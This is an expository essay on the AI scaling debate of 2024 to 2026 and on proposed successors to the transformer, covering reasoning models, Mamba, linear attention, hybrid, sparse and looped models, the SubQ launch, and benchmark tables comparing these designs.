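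OpenAI had already released the next advance that September, a model called o1 that wrote out a long chain of intermediate steps in words before it answered. These steps are called visible reasoning because developers can read them, although OpenAI showed users only a summary. On the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American high-school mathematicians, OpenAI's older GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and the full version of o1 solved 74%.

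Reasoning models start as ordinary pretrained language models. Developers then put them through reinforcement learning on problems with answers that a program can check. OpenAI did not publish its method, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own when it released the model R1 in January 2025. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, the program scores each one, and each attempt gets credit according to how it did relative to the others:

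credit = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two reach the right answer. Those two score 1 and the other six score 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success gets a credit of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the successful attempts more probable and those in the failures less probable. If the model succeeds more often when it checks its work or abandons a bad approach, training will strengthen those habits without anyone having to show it how to reason. If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so developers need a supply of problems that the model solves only some of the time.

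Writing out the steps helps because a transformer passes numbers through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, however hard the question. That limits how much calculation it can do if it has to answer at once. Writing a thousand tokens first takes it through the layers a thousand more times, and through attention it can use everything it has written so far.

Reasoning models made it worthwhile to scale the compute used for reinforcement learning and inference. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy on AIME problems rose fairly steadily each time it multiplied either kind of compute. Neither kind of scaling depended on more text from the web.

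Transformers could improve substantially without a change in architecture. The clearest example is DeepSeek's experiment with a model called R1-Zero, in which the company applied reinforcement learning directly to an existing pretrained transformer. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 16% to 71%, though the training changed only the values of its parameters and left its layers and attention mechanism the same. A weakness in a transformer may therefore come from its training rather than its architecture.

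This training uses a lot of compute for what the model learns. Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that a model may take hundreds of thousands of steps towards a solution and then get a single score, which the training program uses as the signal for every step. He thought that a value function, which estimates partway through whether things are going well, would save a lot of compute. A chess player who loses a piece doesn't need to finish the game to know that something went wrong. But he expected a value function only to speed up learning, not to make anything new possible.

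### "Confident we know how to build AGI"

Altman's public position changed along with the models. On 5 January 2025, he wrote in *Reflections* that OpenAI's staff were "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" (Altman, 2025). This is Altman's exact wording, which Marcus later paraphrased inside quotation marks.

Fourteen months earlier he had said that another breakthrough was needed. Perhaps he thought it had arrived, since in the same post he calls models capable of complex reasoning "the next paradigm". He may also have meant an easier target. According to TIME, OpenAI has traditionally defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", and a machine could meet that definition without discovering any new physics. At Cambridge, Altman had switched to the word "superintelligence" when he brought up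 physics, and in *Reflections* he described superintelligence as OpenAI's next aim. The two statements are therefore compatible, though the later one is much more confident.

It did not mean OpenAI had built AGI. Two weeks later, Fortune (2025) reported that Altman was telling excited fans to lower their expectations a hundredfold.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was the closest thing to a public test of scaling pretraining alone. It was OpenAI's largest model at the time and had not been trained to reason at length. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said that each 0.5 increase in the version number had meant roughly ten times more pretraining compute. On Kaplan and colleagues' curve, a tenfold increase would cut the loss by only about 11%, so there was no reason to expect a dramatic improvement.

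GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4o, but unevenly. On a set of short factual questions, it gave a wrong answer 37% of the time, compared with 62% for GPT-4o. Marcus had predicted that larger models would go on making things up, and GPT-4.5 still did, though less often. It solved 37% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, compared with 9% for GPT-4o and 87% for o3-mini, a small and cheap reasoning model. OpenAI charged developers 15 to 30 times as much for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, and withdrew it from the API within five months. Scaling pretraining still worked, but for tasks like mathematics, OpenAI got much more for the same money by spending it on reinforcement learning.

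GPT-5 followed in August 2025, after more than two years of expectation. In October 2023 Bill Gates had predicted that it would not be much better than GPT-4. When it appeared, Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming", and many users were also disappointed.

The measurements do not support Gates. The evaluation group METR estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. That length was about five minutes for GPT-4 and two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. But OpenAI's reasoning model o3, released four months before GPT-5, had already reached about an hour and a half. GPT-5 therefore looked like a much smaller step to people who compared it with the last model they had used than to people who compared it with GPT-4.

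GPT-5 was a poor test of scaling up pretraining. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used less compute to train it than to train GPT-4.5, because the company was putting its effort into reinforcement learning. Users' disappointment with GPT-5 therefore did not show that a much larger pretraining run would fail.

### Still useful, not enough, or the wrong road

In December 2025, Marcus wrote in *"Scale Is All You Need" is dead* that the field had come to agree with him. He said of the idea that scaling would lead to general intelligence, "I said it would never work. It didn't." He cited growing scepticism among researchers at NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, and surveys in which most companies saw little return on their AI spending.

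By then, skeptics were making at least three different claims: that scaling had stopped helping, that it still helped but wouldn't be enough for AGI, and that language models were the wrong approach from the start. Marcus's evidence from NeurIPS is mostly relevant to the second claim. The business surveys aren't very direct evidence for or against any of the three, because companies can be slow to profit from a technology that is improving fast.

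Few prominent researchers thought that scaling had stopped helping. Hassabis told Google DeepMind's podcast on 16 December 2025 that his company had never seen progress hit a wall. He granted that returns might be diminishing, but complained that people take this to mean no returns at all. There is "a lot of room", he said, between exponential growth and a standstill. New models no longer doubled their scores on every test, but he considered the gains well worth the investment. He also said that models could help with the shortage of text by generating their own training data in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

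Hassabis was less sure that scaling would be enough. Earlier that month, he had told the news site Axios that developers must push scaling "to the maximum", according to Business Insider. He said that scaled-up versions of current systems would be at least a key component of AGI and "could be the entirety" of it, but he suspected that AGI would also need one or two other breakthroughs. TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*, a summary of the interview, describes them as "transformer-level" breakthroughs. If that was Hassabis's own phrase, he had gone further than Altman would two months later, because he tied advances of that size to AGI itself. He said on the podcast that half of Google DeepMind's effort went into scaling and half into innovation.

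He noted that models could win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and then make trivial mistakes in logic. They also stopped learning after training, and he called continual learning, the ability to keep learning during use, a "critical missing piece". It isn't obvious that either weakness comes from the architecture.

Sutskever was firmer that scaling would fall short. In the interview with Patel, published on 25 November 2025, he called the years from 2012 to 2020 an age of research and those from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said companies loved scaling because it was a low-risk way to invest, but pretraining data is finite, and he did not believe that a hundred times more scale would transform everything. He said current methods would "go some distance and then peter out". Three days later he clarified that he expected scaling to keep bringing improvements, but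 that "something important" would still be missing, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025).

Sutskever thought that what models lacked was generalisation. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thought that models resemble the first. He argued that evolution might explain why people learn to see and move so easily, but that it can't have prepared them for mathematics or coding, which are too recent, so people must have a better way of learning. He said he had ideas about what it was, and SSI had raised $3 billion on the strength of such ideas, but he wouldn't share them, so this part of his case can't be checked.

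Sutskever also argued that a laboratory may not need the largest computers to find a successor to the transformer, a point that favours Altman's bet. Google's researchers developed the transformer on no more than 64 chips, which he reckoned were worth about two of today's. Patel answered that the transformer became famous only after people had validated it at larger and larger scales. Sutskever agreed but thought SSI had enough compute to prove its ideas.

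Others were more optimistic. *AGI, ASI, A*I* (2026), on John D. Cook's blog, quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, extrapolating from the rate of progress to AGI "by 2026 or 2027". It also argues against assuming that nothing more is needed, because people could have assumed the same around the release of GPT-4, and the field would then have missed reasoning models and tool use.

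LeCun and the computer scientist Richard Sutton went further than Sutskever and Hassabis by rejecting language models as the foundation. LeCun told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in March 2025 that scaling them up would not lead to human-level AI, and late that year he announced he was leaving Meta to start a company that would build world models. He had long argued that errors accumulate when a model generates text one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of putting the answer irrecoverably off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 1%, that chance is 37% after 100 tokens and almost zero after 1,000.

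Reasoning models count against this argument, since they do better when they write thousands of tokens. The formula assumes that a model can never recover from a mistake, but reinforcement learning rewards models for noticing mistakes and going back. This doesn't address LeCun's other argument, that text contains too little about how the physical world behaves. Hassabis partly agreed with that argument and thought that robotics would need world models. But he rejected LeCun's conclusion, and a month later he told Big Technology that he was only unsure whether large models like Google's would be a key component of AGI or the only component.

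Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, wrote "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay that many people cite in favour of scaling. In it he argued that general methods that use more compute eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*, he said that language models might turn out to be among the methods that get beaten, because they get their knowledge from human writing even though they use enormous compute. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

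Sutton's deeper objection was that a language model learns to predict what a person would say, not what will happen in the world. He argued that it has no goal, so nothing makes one response better than another, and that it does not learn when something unexpected happens. Patel replied that models trained by reinforcement learning do have goals, such as finding a correct proof. Sutton accepted this for mathematics but not for the empirical world, where the consequences of an action have to be learned by trying it.

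Patel then asked why developers could not start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton conceded that this was possible in principle. But in practice, he said, researchers who start from human knowledge always get locked into it and lose to those who don't, though he admitted he was speculating about why. R1-Zero is some evidence against him, because it started from human text and improved enormously by trial and error. But it learned only during training, on problems with known answers, and Sutton wants a system that learns continually from experience. He has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build one, and estimates that language models contribute about a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

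Sutton was mostly talking about what a system learns from and when, although Patel summed up his position as a need for "some new architecture to enable continual learning". His objection would still apply to a successor to the transformer that learned from the same text and stopped learning when its developers released it, however much compute it saved.

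## Designs that make a model's memory cheaper, 2023 to 2026

Most of the proposed successors to the transformer since 2023 are designed to reduce the computing resources a model needs to store and search the text it has already processed. They need far less than a transformer on long texts. But when researchers train both on the same data, the new designs learn only slightly better, and the most successful ones still contain some attention layers.

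### What a long document costs

When a transformer writes text, it compares each new token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens and mixes their values. The old keys and values don't change, so the program stores them instead of recomputing them. This store, called the key-value cache, grows with every token.

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, a fairly conventional transformer from 2024, has 80 layers. Each layer keeps 8 keys and 8 values per token, each of them a list of 128 numbers, and each number takes 2 bytes. So one token takes up:

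80 × (8 + 8) × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

A 300-page book might contain 130,000 tokens, and the cache of its keys and values would fill about 43 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, and the model's parameters need about 141 gigabytes. If ten people ask about ten different books at once, the caches take up three times as much memory as the model. The chips also have to read a book's whole cache to generate each token of the answer.

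Developers had already reduced this memory use without replacing attention. Llama shares each key and value among eight queries, and without this sharing the book would need 341 gigabytes. The Chinese company DeepSeek compresses the keys and values into shorter lists. These methods divide the cache's size by a fixed number, so a text twice as long still needs twice the memory. The number of scores attention computes also still grows with the square of the text's length.

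### State-space models

State-space models return to the LSTM's fixed-size memory but remove the reason it trained so slowly. Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced the best-known of them, Mamba, in December 2023, and simplified it as Mamba-2 the next year. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, write the update rule of both versions like this:

hₜ = αₜhₜ₋₁ + ΔₜBₜxₜ, with αₜ = e^(ΔₜAₜ)

yₜ = Cₜᵀhₜ

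h is the memory, x is the new input and y is the output. B controls where in the memory the new input goes, and C controls what the layer reads out. Δ is positive and A is negative, so α lies between 0 and 1 and acts like the LSTM's forget gate. Δ sets both how much the layer forgets and how much it writes. If A is −1, a Δ of 0.05 keeps 95% of the old memory and gives the new input a weight of 0.05, while a Δ of 2 keeps 14% and gives it a weight of 2.

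An LSTM has to run its steps in order because its gates depend on the previous hidden state. Mamba computes Δ, B and C from its input and not from its memory. If w stands for whatever a step writes, two steps therefore collapse into one:

h₂ = (α₂α₁)h₀ + (α₂w₁ + w₂)

Mamba can reduce the effect of any stretch of text on its memory to one multiplication and one addition. A chip can process many stretches at once and then combine the results, so Mamba trains in parallel, as a transformer does. Its compute grows in proportion to the length of the text, while its memory stays the same size.

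In exchange for this speed, Mamba-2 is limited in how it can change its memory. It multiplies each part by a number between 0 and 1, which can shrink a stored value but can't flip its sign. On a test of whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s, Mamba-2 scored 0.9, where chance is about 0 and 100 is perfect. A one-layer LSTM can learn this task. Mamba-3, released in March 2026, can also rotate pairs of memory entries. It scored 100 on the same test, because a half turn at every 1 switches a stored value between +1 and −1, which tracks whether the count is odd.

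Lahoti and colleagues made two other changes. The first mixes the previous token's input into each update, in a proportion that the model computes as it reads. The second, a "multi-input" version of Mamba-3, makes better use of the chip. To generate a token, earlier versions did about 2.5 operations for each byte fetched from memory. An H100 can do about 295 in the time it takes to fetch one byte, so most of the chip sat idle. The multi-input version does up to four times as many operations per byte and takes hardly any longer.

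Mamba-3 saves time when writing text, at least up to 16,384 tokens. In Lahoti and colleagues' timings, the basic Mamba-3 and a small Llama transformer took about equally long on sequences of 512 tokens. At 16,384 tokens, the transformer took seven times as long to read a prompt and write a continuation, although it was about a quarter faster at reading the prompt.

### Linear attention and the delta rule

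Linear attention arrives at almost the same place from the other direction. If an attention layer leaves out the softmax function, its output for a query q is the sum of (q·kᵢ)vᵢ over all earlier tokens. The same sum can be written as a single table S, built from every key and value, multiplied by q:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

output = Sₜqₜ

The layer can throw away the separate keys and values because all the information it uses is in S, which stays the same size. Mamba-2 is a version of this rule with forgetting added.

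Simple addition causes trouble when a text changes its mind. Suppose it gives the hour of a meeting as 2 and later moves it to 5, and the layer files both numbers under the same key, of length 1. Reading that key back returns 7. The delta rule looks up what the table already holds for the key and writes only the correction:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

With β at 1, the layer retrieves 2, adds the difference of 3 and afterwards returns 5. With β at 0.5, it would return 3.5. Gated DeltaNet, from researchers at MIT and Nvidia, also shrinks all the values in the table a little at each step, as Mamba-2 does. Kimi Delta Attention, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shrinks the values in different parts of the table at different rates.

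### Good at prediction, bad at recall

Lahoti and colleagues trained these designs and a transformer on the same 100 billion tokens of educational web text, in pieces of about 2,000 tokens. The table gives results for models with 1.5 billion parameters. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and lower is better. The average covers seven multiple-choice and word-prediction tests. The last two columns show how well the models extracted particular facts from web pages and from documents of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

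| Model | Perplexity | Average accuracy | Web pages | FDA documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 10.51 | 55.4 | 48.9 | 58.4 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 10.45 | 55.8 | 32.7 | 28.3 |
| Mamba-2 | 10.47 | 55.7 | 30.7 | 23.7 |
| Mamba-3, basic | 10.35 | 56.4 | 28.5 | 23.4 |
| Mamba-3, multi-input | 10.24 | 57.6 | 36.3 | 29.3 |

All four fixed-memory models predict text a little better than the transformer but are far worse at finding a detail in a document, a weakness that a developer would miss by looking only at the loss. The basic Mamba-3 has a better perplexity than Mamba-2 but is no better at finding details in either kind of document.

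Any fixed-size memory must fail at some recall. A memory of b bits can be in only 2ᵇ states, so if there are more possible texts than that, two different texts must leave it in the same state, and the model can't tell them apart afterwards. But this limit is far above the text lengths at which current models fail. According to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), each Mamba-2 layer in Nvidia's model has 64 heads (separate memories that work side by side), each with 64 × 128 numbers. That makes 524,288 numbers per layer, compared with 1,000 in the earlier LSTM example. At 16 bits each, they could in principle hold about half a million random tokens exactly, whereas the models in the table failed on texts of 2,000 tokens.

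Fixed-memory models fail early partly because of how they store information. A table whose keys have 128 numbers can keep at most 128 associations completely separate. Beyond that, the keys overlap and every lookup also returns part of other entries. The model must also select what to store before the question arrives. If a form contains forty serial numbers and a question about one of them comes at the end, a transformer can go back to the right token, but a fixed-memory model can answer only if it stored that number.

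The transformer did worse, however, in a test on texts longer than those it was trained on. After training on texts of about 2,000 tokens, it never found a fact hidden in a text of 4,096 tokens, while the basic Mamba-3 found it 88% of the time in the easiest version of the test. Lahoti and colleagues suspect that the transformer failed because of how it marked the positions of tokens. Attention gives a model access to every token in the text, but the model still has to learn to use that access at longer lengths.

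### Hybrid models

A hybrid model uses a fixed-size memory in most layers and attention in the rest. Lahoti and colleagues combined five Mamba-3 layers with each attention layer, which raised the score on the FDA documents from 23.4 to 65.9, higher than the pure transformer's. A model seems to need to search the whole text in only some of its layers.

The largest controlled comparison comes from Moonshot AI, which released Kimi Linear in October 2025. The company trained a hybrid and a full-attention model, each with 48 billion parameters, on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. The hybrid had three layers of Kimi Delta Attention for each layer of full attention. It scored 51.0 on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU exam, against 47.2 for the full-attention model. On RULER, a set of retrieval tasks, it scored 84.3 against 81.3 with texts of 128,000 tokens. Because only a quarter of the hybrid's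 layers kept a cache, its cache was up to 75% smaller, and it generated text up to six times as fast at a million tokens.

Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, from September 2025, uses the same three-to-one pattern with Gated DeltaNet. Alibaba reported that it beat the older Qwen3-32B with less than a tenth of the training compute. That is weak evidence about the effect of the memory design, though, because Qwen3-Next, unlike Qwen3-32B, is also a mixture-of-experts model.

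Mixture-of-experts reduces the computation each token needs but not the memory the model needs. The model contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* describes a model in which each token uses 6 of 128 experts, plus 2 that all tokens share. Only 3.2 billion of the model's 31.6 billion parameters are active for any one token. But the chips still have to hold all 31.6 billion, and using experts doesn't change the size of the key-value cache.

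Nvidia uses both methods together. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a family of models made mostly of alternating Mamba-2 and mixture-of-experts layers, with only a few attention layers. The middle model has 120 billion parameters and accepts up to a million tokens, according to the *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), which covers a Welsh-language model built on it. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) extends the design to 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion are active. Hybrids were therefore in use outside research well before the end of 2026. Nvidia's releases show that the design works at this size, but they don't show that it beats an equally well-trained transformer.

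MiniMax, another Chinese developer, built its M1 model as a hybrid but returned to full attention in every layer of M2. Its engineers explained that their hybrids had matched full attention on standard tests but, at larger scale, did clearly worse on questions that required several steps of reasoning. The software for running hybrids was also less mature. Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues cite this case as a warning about hybrids in *SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report*, though they work for Subquadratic, a startup that sells an alternative. MiniMax's experience with hybrids conflicts with Moonshot's, but the two companies used different kinds of linear attention, so the details of the fixed-size memory probably matter a good deal.

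If a quarter of a hybrid's layers use attention, attention takes a quarter of the computation it takes in an ordinary transformer at every text length, and the whole model gets closer to that ratio as the text gets longer. Ramirez and colleagues are therefore wrong to argue that a hybrid's efficiency also shrinks back towards that of a transformer on longer texts. They are right that the computation still grows with the square of the length. For the 300-page book, a three-to-one version of Llama would need about 11 gigabytes of cache instead of 43, and ten such books would again need more than one chip.

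### Sparse attention

In sparse attention, each token attends to only some of the earlier ones. The simplest kind limits each token to a fixed number of the most recent tokens. This saves memory as well as computation, because the layer can discard the keys and values of older tokens. Google's Gemma models use such layers alongside full attention, because a layer with a fixed window can't access anything older.

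DeepSeek's V3.2 model, from 2025, instead chooses which tokens to read by their content. A small network, the "lightning indexer", gives every earlier token a rough score, and the main attention then reads only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. The model still has to store all the keys and values, since a later token may need any of them, so this method saves computation but not memory. The main attention now needs the same amount of computation for each new token however long the text is. But the indexer still compares every token with every earlier one, so its computation per token grows with the text. Ramirez and colleagues calculate that the indexer needs more computation than the main attention beyond about 52,000 tokens, and 16 times as much at a million.

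Even so, on the same figures, the indexer and the main attention together need about a fifteenth of the operations of full attention at a million tokens, and about a sixteenth at 12 million. The number of operations still grows with the square of the text's length, but DeepSeek has divided it by a large constant. Its V4 model divides it again by compressing the text before the indexer searches it.

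### What the theorems rule out

In 2023, Josh Alman and Zhao Song showed that, in an important case, almost certainly no method can compute full attention in less than quadratic time. Their proof assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis, an unproved but widely used conjecture which implies that no method can solve the hardest logic puzzles much faster than by trying every combination. If the hypothesis is true, no algorithm can compute attention accurately for all inputs of length n in time that grows like n^1.99, or with any other exponent below 2, once the entries in the queries and keys exceed a certain size. This threshold grows very slowly, like the square root of log n. For entries below it, Alman and Song gave an algorithm that takes nearly linear time.

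A model that needs less computation could, however, solve the same tasks without imitating attention. Alman and Hantao Yu addressed this possibility in 2024 with the task of finding the two most similar documents in a large collection, where a thousand documents form 499,500 pairs. They showed that a small transformer can do this task. They also showed that, under a similar conjecture, no method can do it in much less than quadratic time, so neither Mamba nor any other model whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text can do it.

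These results concern the worst case, where the input has no clues about which tokens belong together. Ordinary text is full of such clues, so a method that fails on contrived inputs may still work well on contracts and computer code. The theorems also ignore constant factors, so they don't rule out hybrids or DeepSeek's indexer, which are still quadratic. And they don't cover approximations less accurate than the proofs require, which may be good enough for a language model.

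These results concern how much time certain computations take, and they don't set a limit on what transformers can do. If anything, they favour the transformer, because a design whose computing time grows more slowly must give something up. They don't show whether that loss would matter to users.

### SubQ

Subquadratic, a Miami company, came out of stealth in May 2026 with $29 million and a model called SubQ. It claimed that its attention ran 52 times faster than FlashAttention, the standard program for computing full attention, and that its research model could work with up to 12 million tokens. The Next Web reported that the company's claims were bold enough to draw comparisons with Theranos, the fraudulent blood-testing company. SubQ uses a form of sparse attention that chooses tokens by content, as DeepSeek's does, but the company says the computation needed to choose them grows only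 in proportion to the length of the text.

Subquadratic's launch figures gave some reason for caution. On MRCR v2, which tests whether a model can retrieve several pieces of information from a long text, the research model scored 83. In a third-party check, the version the company meant to sell scored 65.9, below the 74 that Subquadratic listed for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Subquadratic also said its model cut compute by 63%, a factor of 2.7. A month later, its technical report gave a much larger reduction, a factor of 64.5 for a million tokens, though the two figures may describe different comparisons.

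The company released that report on 16 June with *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026). It gives more detail but leaves out the most important part, the mechanism, which Ramirez and colleagues say is outside its scope. They took an existing open-weight model (whose parameters anybody can download), replaced its attention and trained it further on long texts. When they hid one sentence in a text, the new model found it every time at 1 and 2 million tokens, and in 49 of 50 trials (98%) at 12 million. It also scored 99% on RULER at 128,000 tokens.

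A hidden sentence with a unique label is about the easiest thing to find by content, so finding one is a weak test of whether the model can reason over a long text. Ramirez and colleagues didn't publish the original model's scores either. SubQ's 85.4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, looks good, but without the original's score nobody can tell whether the new attention weakened the model. The team also stopped using MRCR as a guide, saying that versions with higher scores often did worse on practical tasks. This may well be true, but team members scored those tasks themselves.

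The speed figures are for a single attention layer, not the whole model. At a million tokens, the layer took just under a second on an H100, compared with 54 seconds for FlashAttention-2. That 56-fold speedup is somewhat overstated, because a faster version of FlashAttention for that chip had already come out in 2024.

The data company Appen published independent test results in mid-June that confirmed part of the claimed gains, according to Clubic's *Une startup affirme avoir une IA plus rapide et moins chère* (2026), but nobody had then measured performance at 12 million tokens. The Next Web wrote that the tests backed up much of the company's claim. Even partial confirmation makes the comparison with Theranos look unfair, but the tests can't show how the method works or when it would fail. At that time, only selected partners could use the model.

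On 2 December 2026, Subquadratic released SubQ Savant, a model that anyone can pay to use. It has a context window of 4 million tokens (Subquadratic, 2026, *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model*), a third of what the company had advertised in May. Alex Whedon, the chief executive, told SiliconANGLE that he wanted customers to get used to a very large window before expanding it (Dotson, 2026, *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model to bring low-cost, ultra-long-context reasoning to agents*).

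Judging from the company's own measurements, Savant is a respectable mid-range model. It scored 84.5% on a test of reasoning across several documents, against 82.2% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, but trailed Sonnet on software engineering (66.4% to 71.0%) and financial tasks (52.2% to 64.8%). At 4 million tokens, it scored 92.6% on RULER, a test much harder than finding one sentence in a long text.

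The best evidence for the central claim is that Savant begins its answer after 10.3 seconds when the prompt has a million tokens and after 45 seconds when it has 4 million. The wait is 4.4 times as long for four times the text. If quadratic attention made up most of the work, it would be closer to 16 times as long. These figures also come from the company, but the service is public and *Efficiency is Intelligence*, from Subquadratic, lists a price of 10 cents per million input tokens, so outsiders can now check them for a few dollars.

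### Measured against the transformer's own gain

The LSTM needed between 7 and several hundred times as much training compute as the transformer to reach the same loss, and roughly 90 times as much at the scale of 2017. None of the newer designs improves on the transformer by nearly that much. Moonshot AI fitted scaling curves to Kimi Linear and to full attention, and found that full attention needed 1.16 times as much compute to reach the same loss. The curves had nearly the same slope, so there is no sign that the gain would grow with larger models.

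A similar figure follows from Lahoti and colleagues' results. Their transformer's loss fell by 0.083 between 880 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and the best Mamba-3 beat the larger transformer by 0.026. At that rate, a transformer about 18% larger would have matched Mamba-3's loss. This is a rough estimate, and it ignores the extra operations the multi-input version needs in training. The difference in loss was about the same at all four sizes tested, from 180 million parameters upwards.

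Such small gains are unsurprising, because most pretraining uses fairly short texts, on which attention is a small part of the work. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, the operations that depend on text length add only about 8% to the rest of the compute for Llama 3.1 70B, which has a width of 8,192, when the texts have 8,000 tokens. A design that removed these operations entirely would save less than a tenth of the compute. Any further saving has to come from learning more from each token, as Kimi Linear apparently does.

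A more efficient memory may help most with generating text, rather than with lowering pretraining loss. Reasoning models and agents write very long texts, and reinforcement learning uses much of its compute to generate attempts. If a hybrid writes several times as fast, a developer can generate several times as many attempts with the same compute. Nobody has shown how much the extra attempts would improve a model.

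On long enough texts, the savings could match the transformer's. If attention took no computation, a model with Llama's width would need fewer operations to read a text, by a factor of about 11 at a million tokens and 90 at nearly 9 million. Few people have texts that long. Whedon told SiliconANGLE that the companies his firm works with typically limit themselves to between 100,000 and 200,000 tokens, and at those lengths the same calculation gives a factor of 2 to 3.

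## Designs that change how a model computes or learns, 2023 to 2026

Three other common complaints about transformers are that they run the same number of layers for every token, that their parameters stop changing when training ends, and that they get most of their knowledge from predicting text. A more efficient memory does not address these complaints.

Reasoning models already ease two of these problems. They compute for longer by writing more tokens, and they learn from attempting tasks as well as from prediction. Since 2023, researchers have also tried more direct remedies, some changing the network and others only its training.

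### Looped models

A looped model runs some of its layers several times for each token. The idea is nearly as old as the transformer. In 2018, transformer co-inventor Łukasz Kaiser and several colleagues tried it in a design called the Universal Transformer.

Most recent versions have three parts. A few ordinary layers, the prelude, process the tokens. A middle block then runs repeatedly, taking its own last output as its next input. Finally, a few more ordinary layers, the coda, turn the result into a prediction. Many versions also feed the prelude's output back in before every pass, so that the block doesn't lose track of the question:

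zₜ₊₁ = R(zₜ, e)

Here R is the block, which uses the same parameters on every pass; z is the state it updates each time; and e is the prelude's output.

Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, built a model with 8 layers in the prelude, 12 in the block and 8 in the coda, and ran the block eight times. The model stores 28 layers (8 + 12 + 8) but executes 112 (8 + 12 × 8 + 8). It has 730 million parameters but does as much arithmetic as an ordinary model with 2.9 billion. For comparison, the team trained two ordinary transformers on the same 336 billion tokens. One had 28 layers, to match the looped model's storage, and the other had 112 separate layers, to match its arithmetic. The table gives the scores of all three models in percent, using a version of the looped model that did not feed the prelude's output back in.

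| Test | 28 layers, run once | 28 layers, looped to 112 | 112 layers, run once |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 29.1 | 62.0 | 64.2 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 12.8 | 32.8 | 47.6 |
| Questions about a passage (DROP) | 31.0 | 39.0 | 40.9 |
| Exams in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 39.9 | 47.3 | 54.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 25.2 | 28.6 | 38.8 |

Looping closed 94% of the gap between the two ordinary models in school mathematics, but only 25% in trivia. Extra passes give a model more steps to work something out, but no more room to store facts. Feeding the prelude's output back in helped with programming and following worked examples, but lowered the MATH500 score by 3.6 points. Huang and colleagues suspect that this keeps pulling the state back towards the question when the calculation should be progressing.

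The 112-layer transformer used about the same compute as the looped model and won every test. Looping saved memory here, not compute.

### What a loop is worth

The most careful measurement comes from Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*. They trained 116 models that ran their middle block one, two, four or eight times. They shrank the block as the number of loops rose, so that every model executed 20 layers. They then fitted a formula for how many parameters a looped model is effectively worth:

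effective parameters = N(once) + r^0.46 × N(looped)

N(once) is the number of parameters that run once, N(looped) is the number in the looped block, and r is the number of loops. A block with 100 million parameters that runs eight times uses as much compute as 800 million parameters that run once, but is equivalent to only 8^0.46 × 100 million, or about 260 million. At four loops, a model with 410 million parameters did as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as an ordinary one with a billion. On the same amount of text, that is a compute-equivalent gain of about 0.6, so on this measure the looped design uses compute less efficiently than the ordinary one. In a test with about 20 times the compute of the largest other runs, the looped model was still behind by about as much.

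The exponent depends on the design. It rose to 0.65 when Schwethelm and colleagues carried two parallel streams of numbers from one loop to the next, so eight passes were worth nearly four blocks instead of 2.6.

Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, found that the benefit of extra loops also levels off. They fitted several formulas to models with up to eight loops and used them to predict the loss at 16. A formula that caps the benefit had less than a third of the error of one like Schwethelm's, in which every extra loop adds something. The cap was higher in mixture-of-experts models, because they can send a token to different experts on each pass. Huang's team confirmed that this matters by forcing their model to reuse the experts from its first pass, which lowered its accuracy on all six tasks they tried.

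At Meta, Chen and colleagues compared a looped model of 1.3 billion parameters with an ordinary one of 2.9 billion, using equal training compute. With five passes, the looped model matched the larger one on two reasoning tests but trailed on the average of all 14 tests, 46.9 against 50.2. On trivia it scored 27 against 40, though it was also trained on only about half as much text. Its average across all the tests rose from 36.6 with one pass to 46.7 with four, but only to 46.9 with five.

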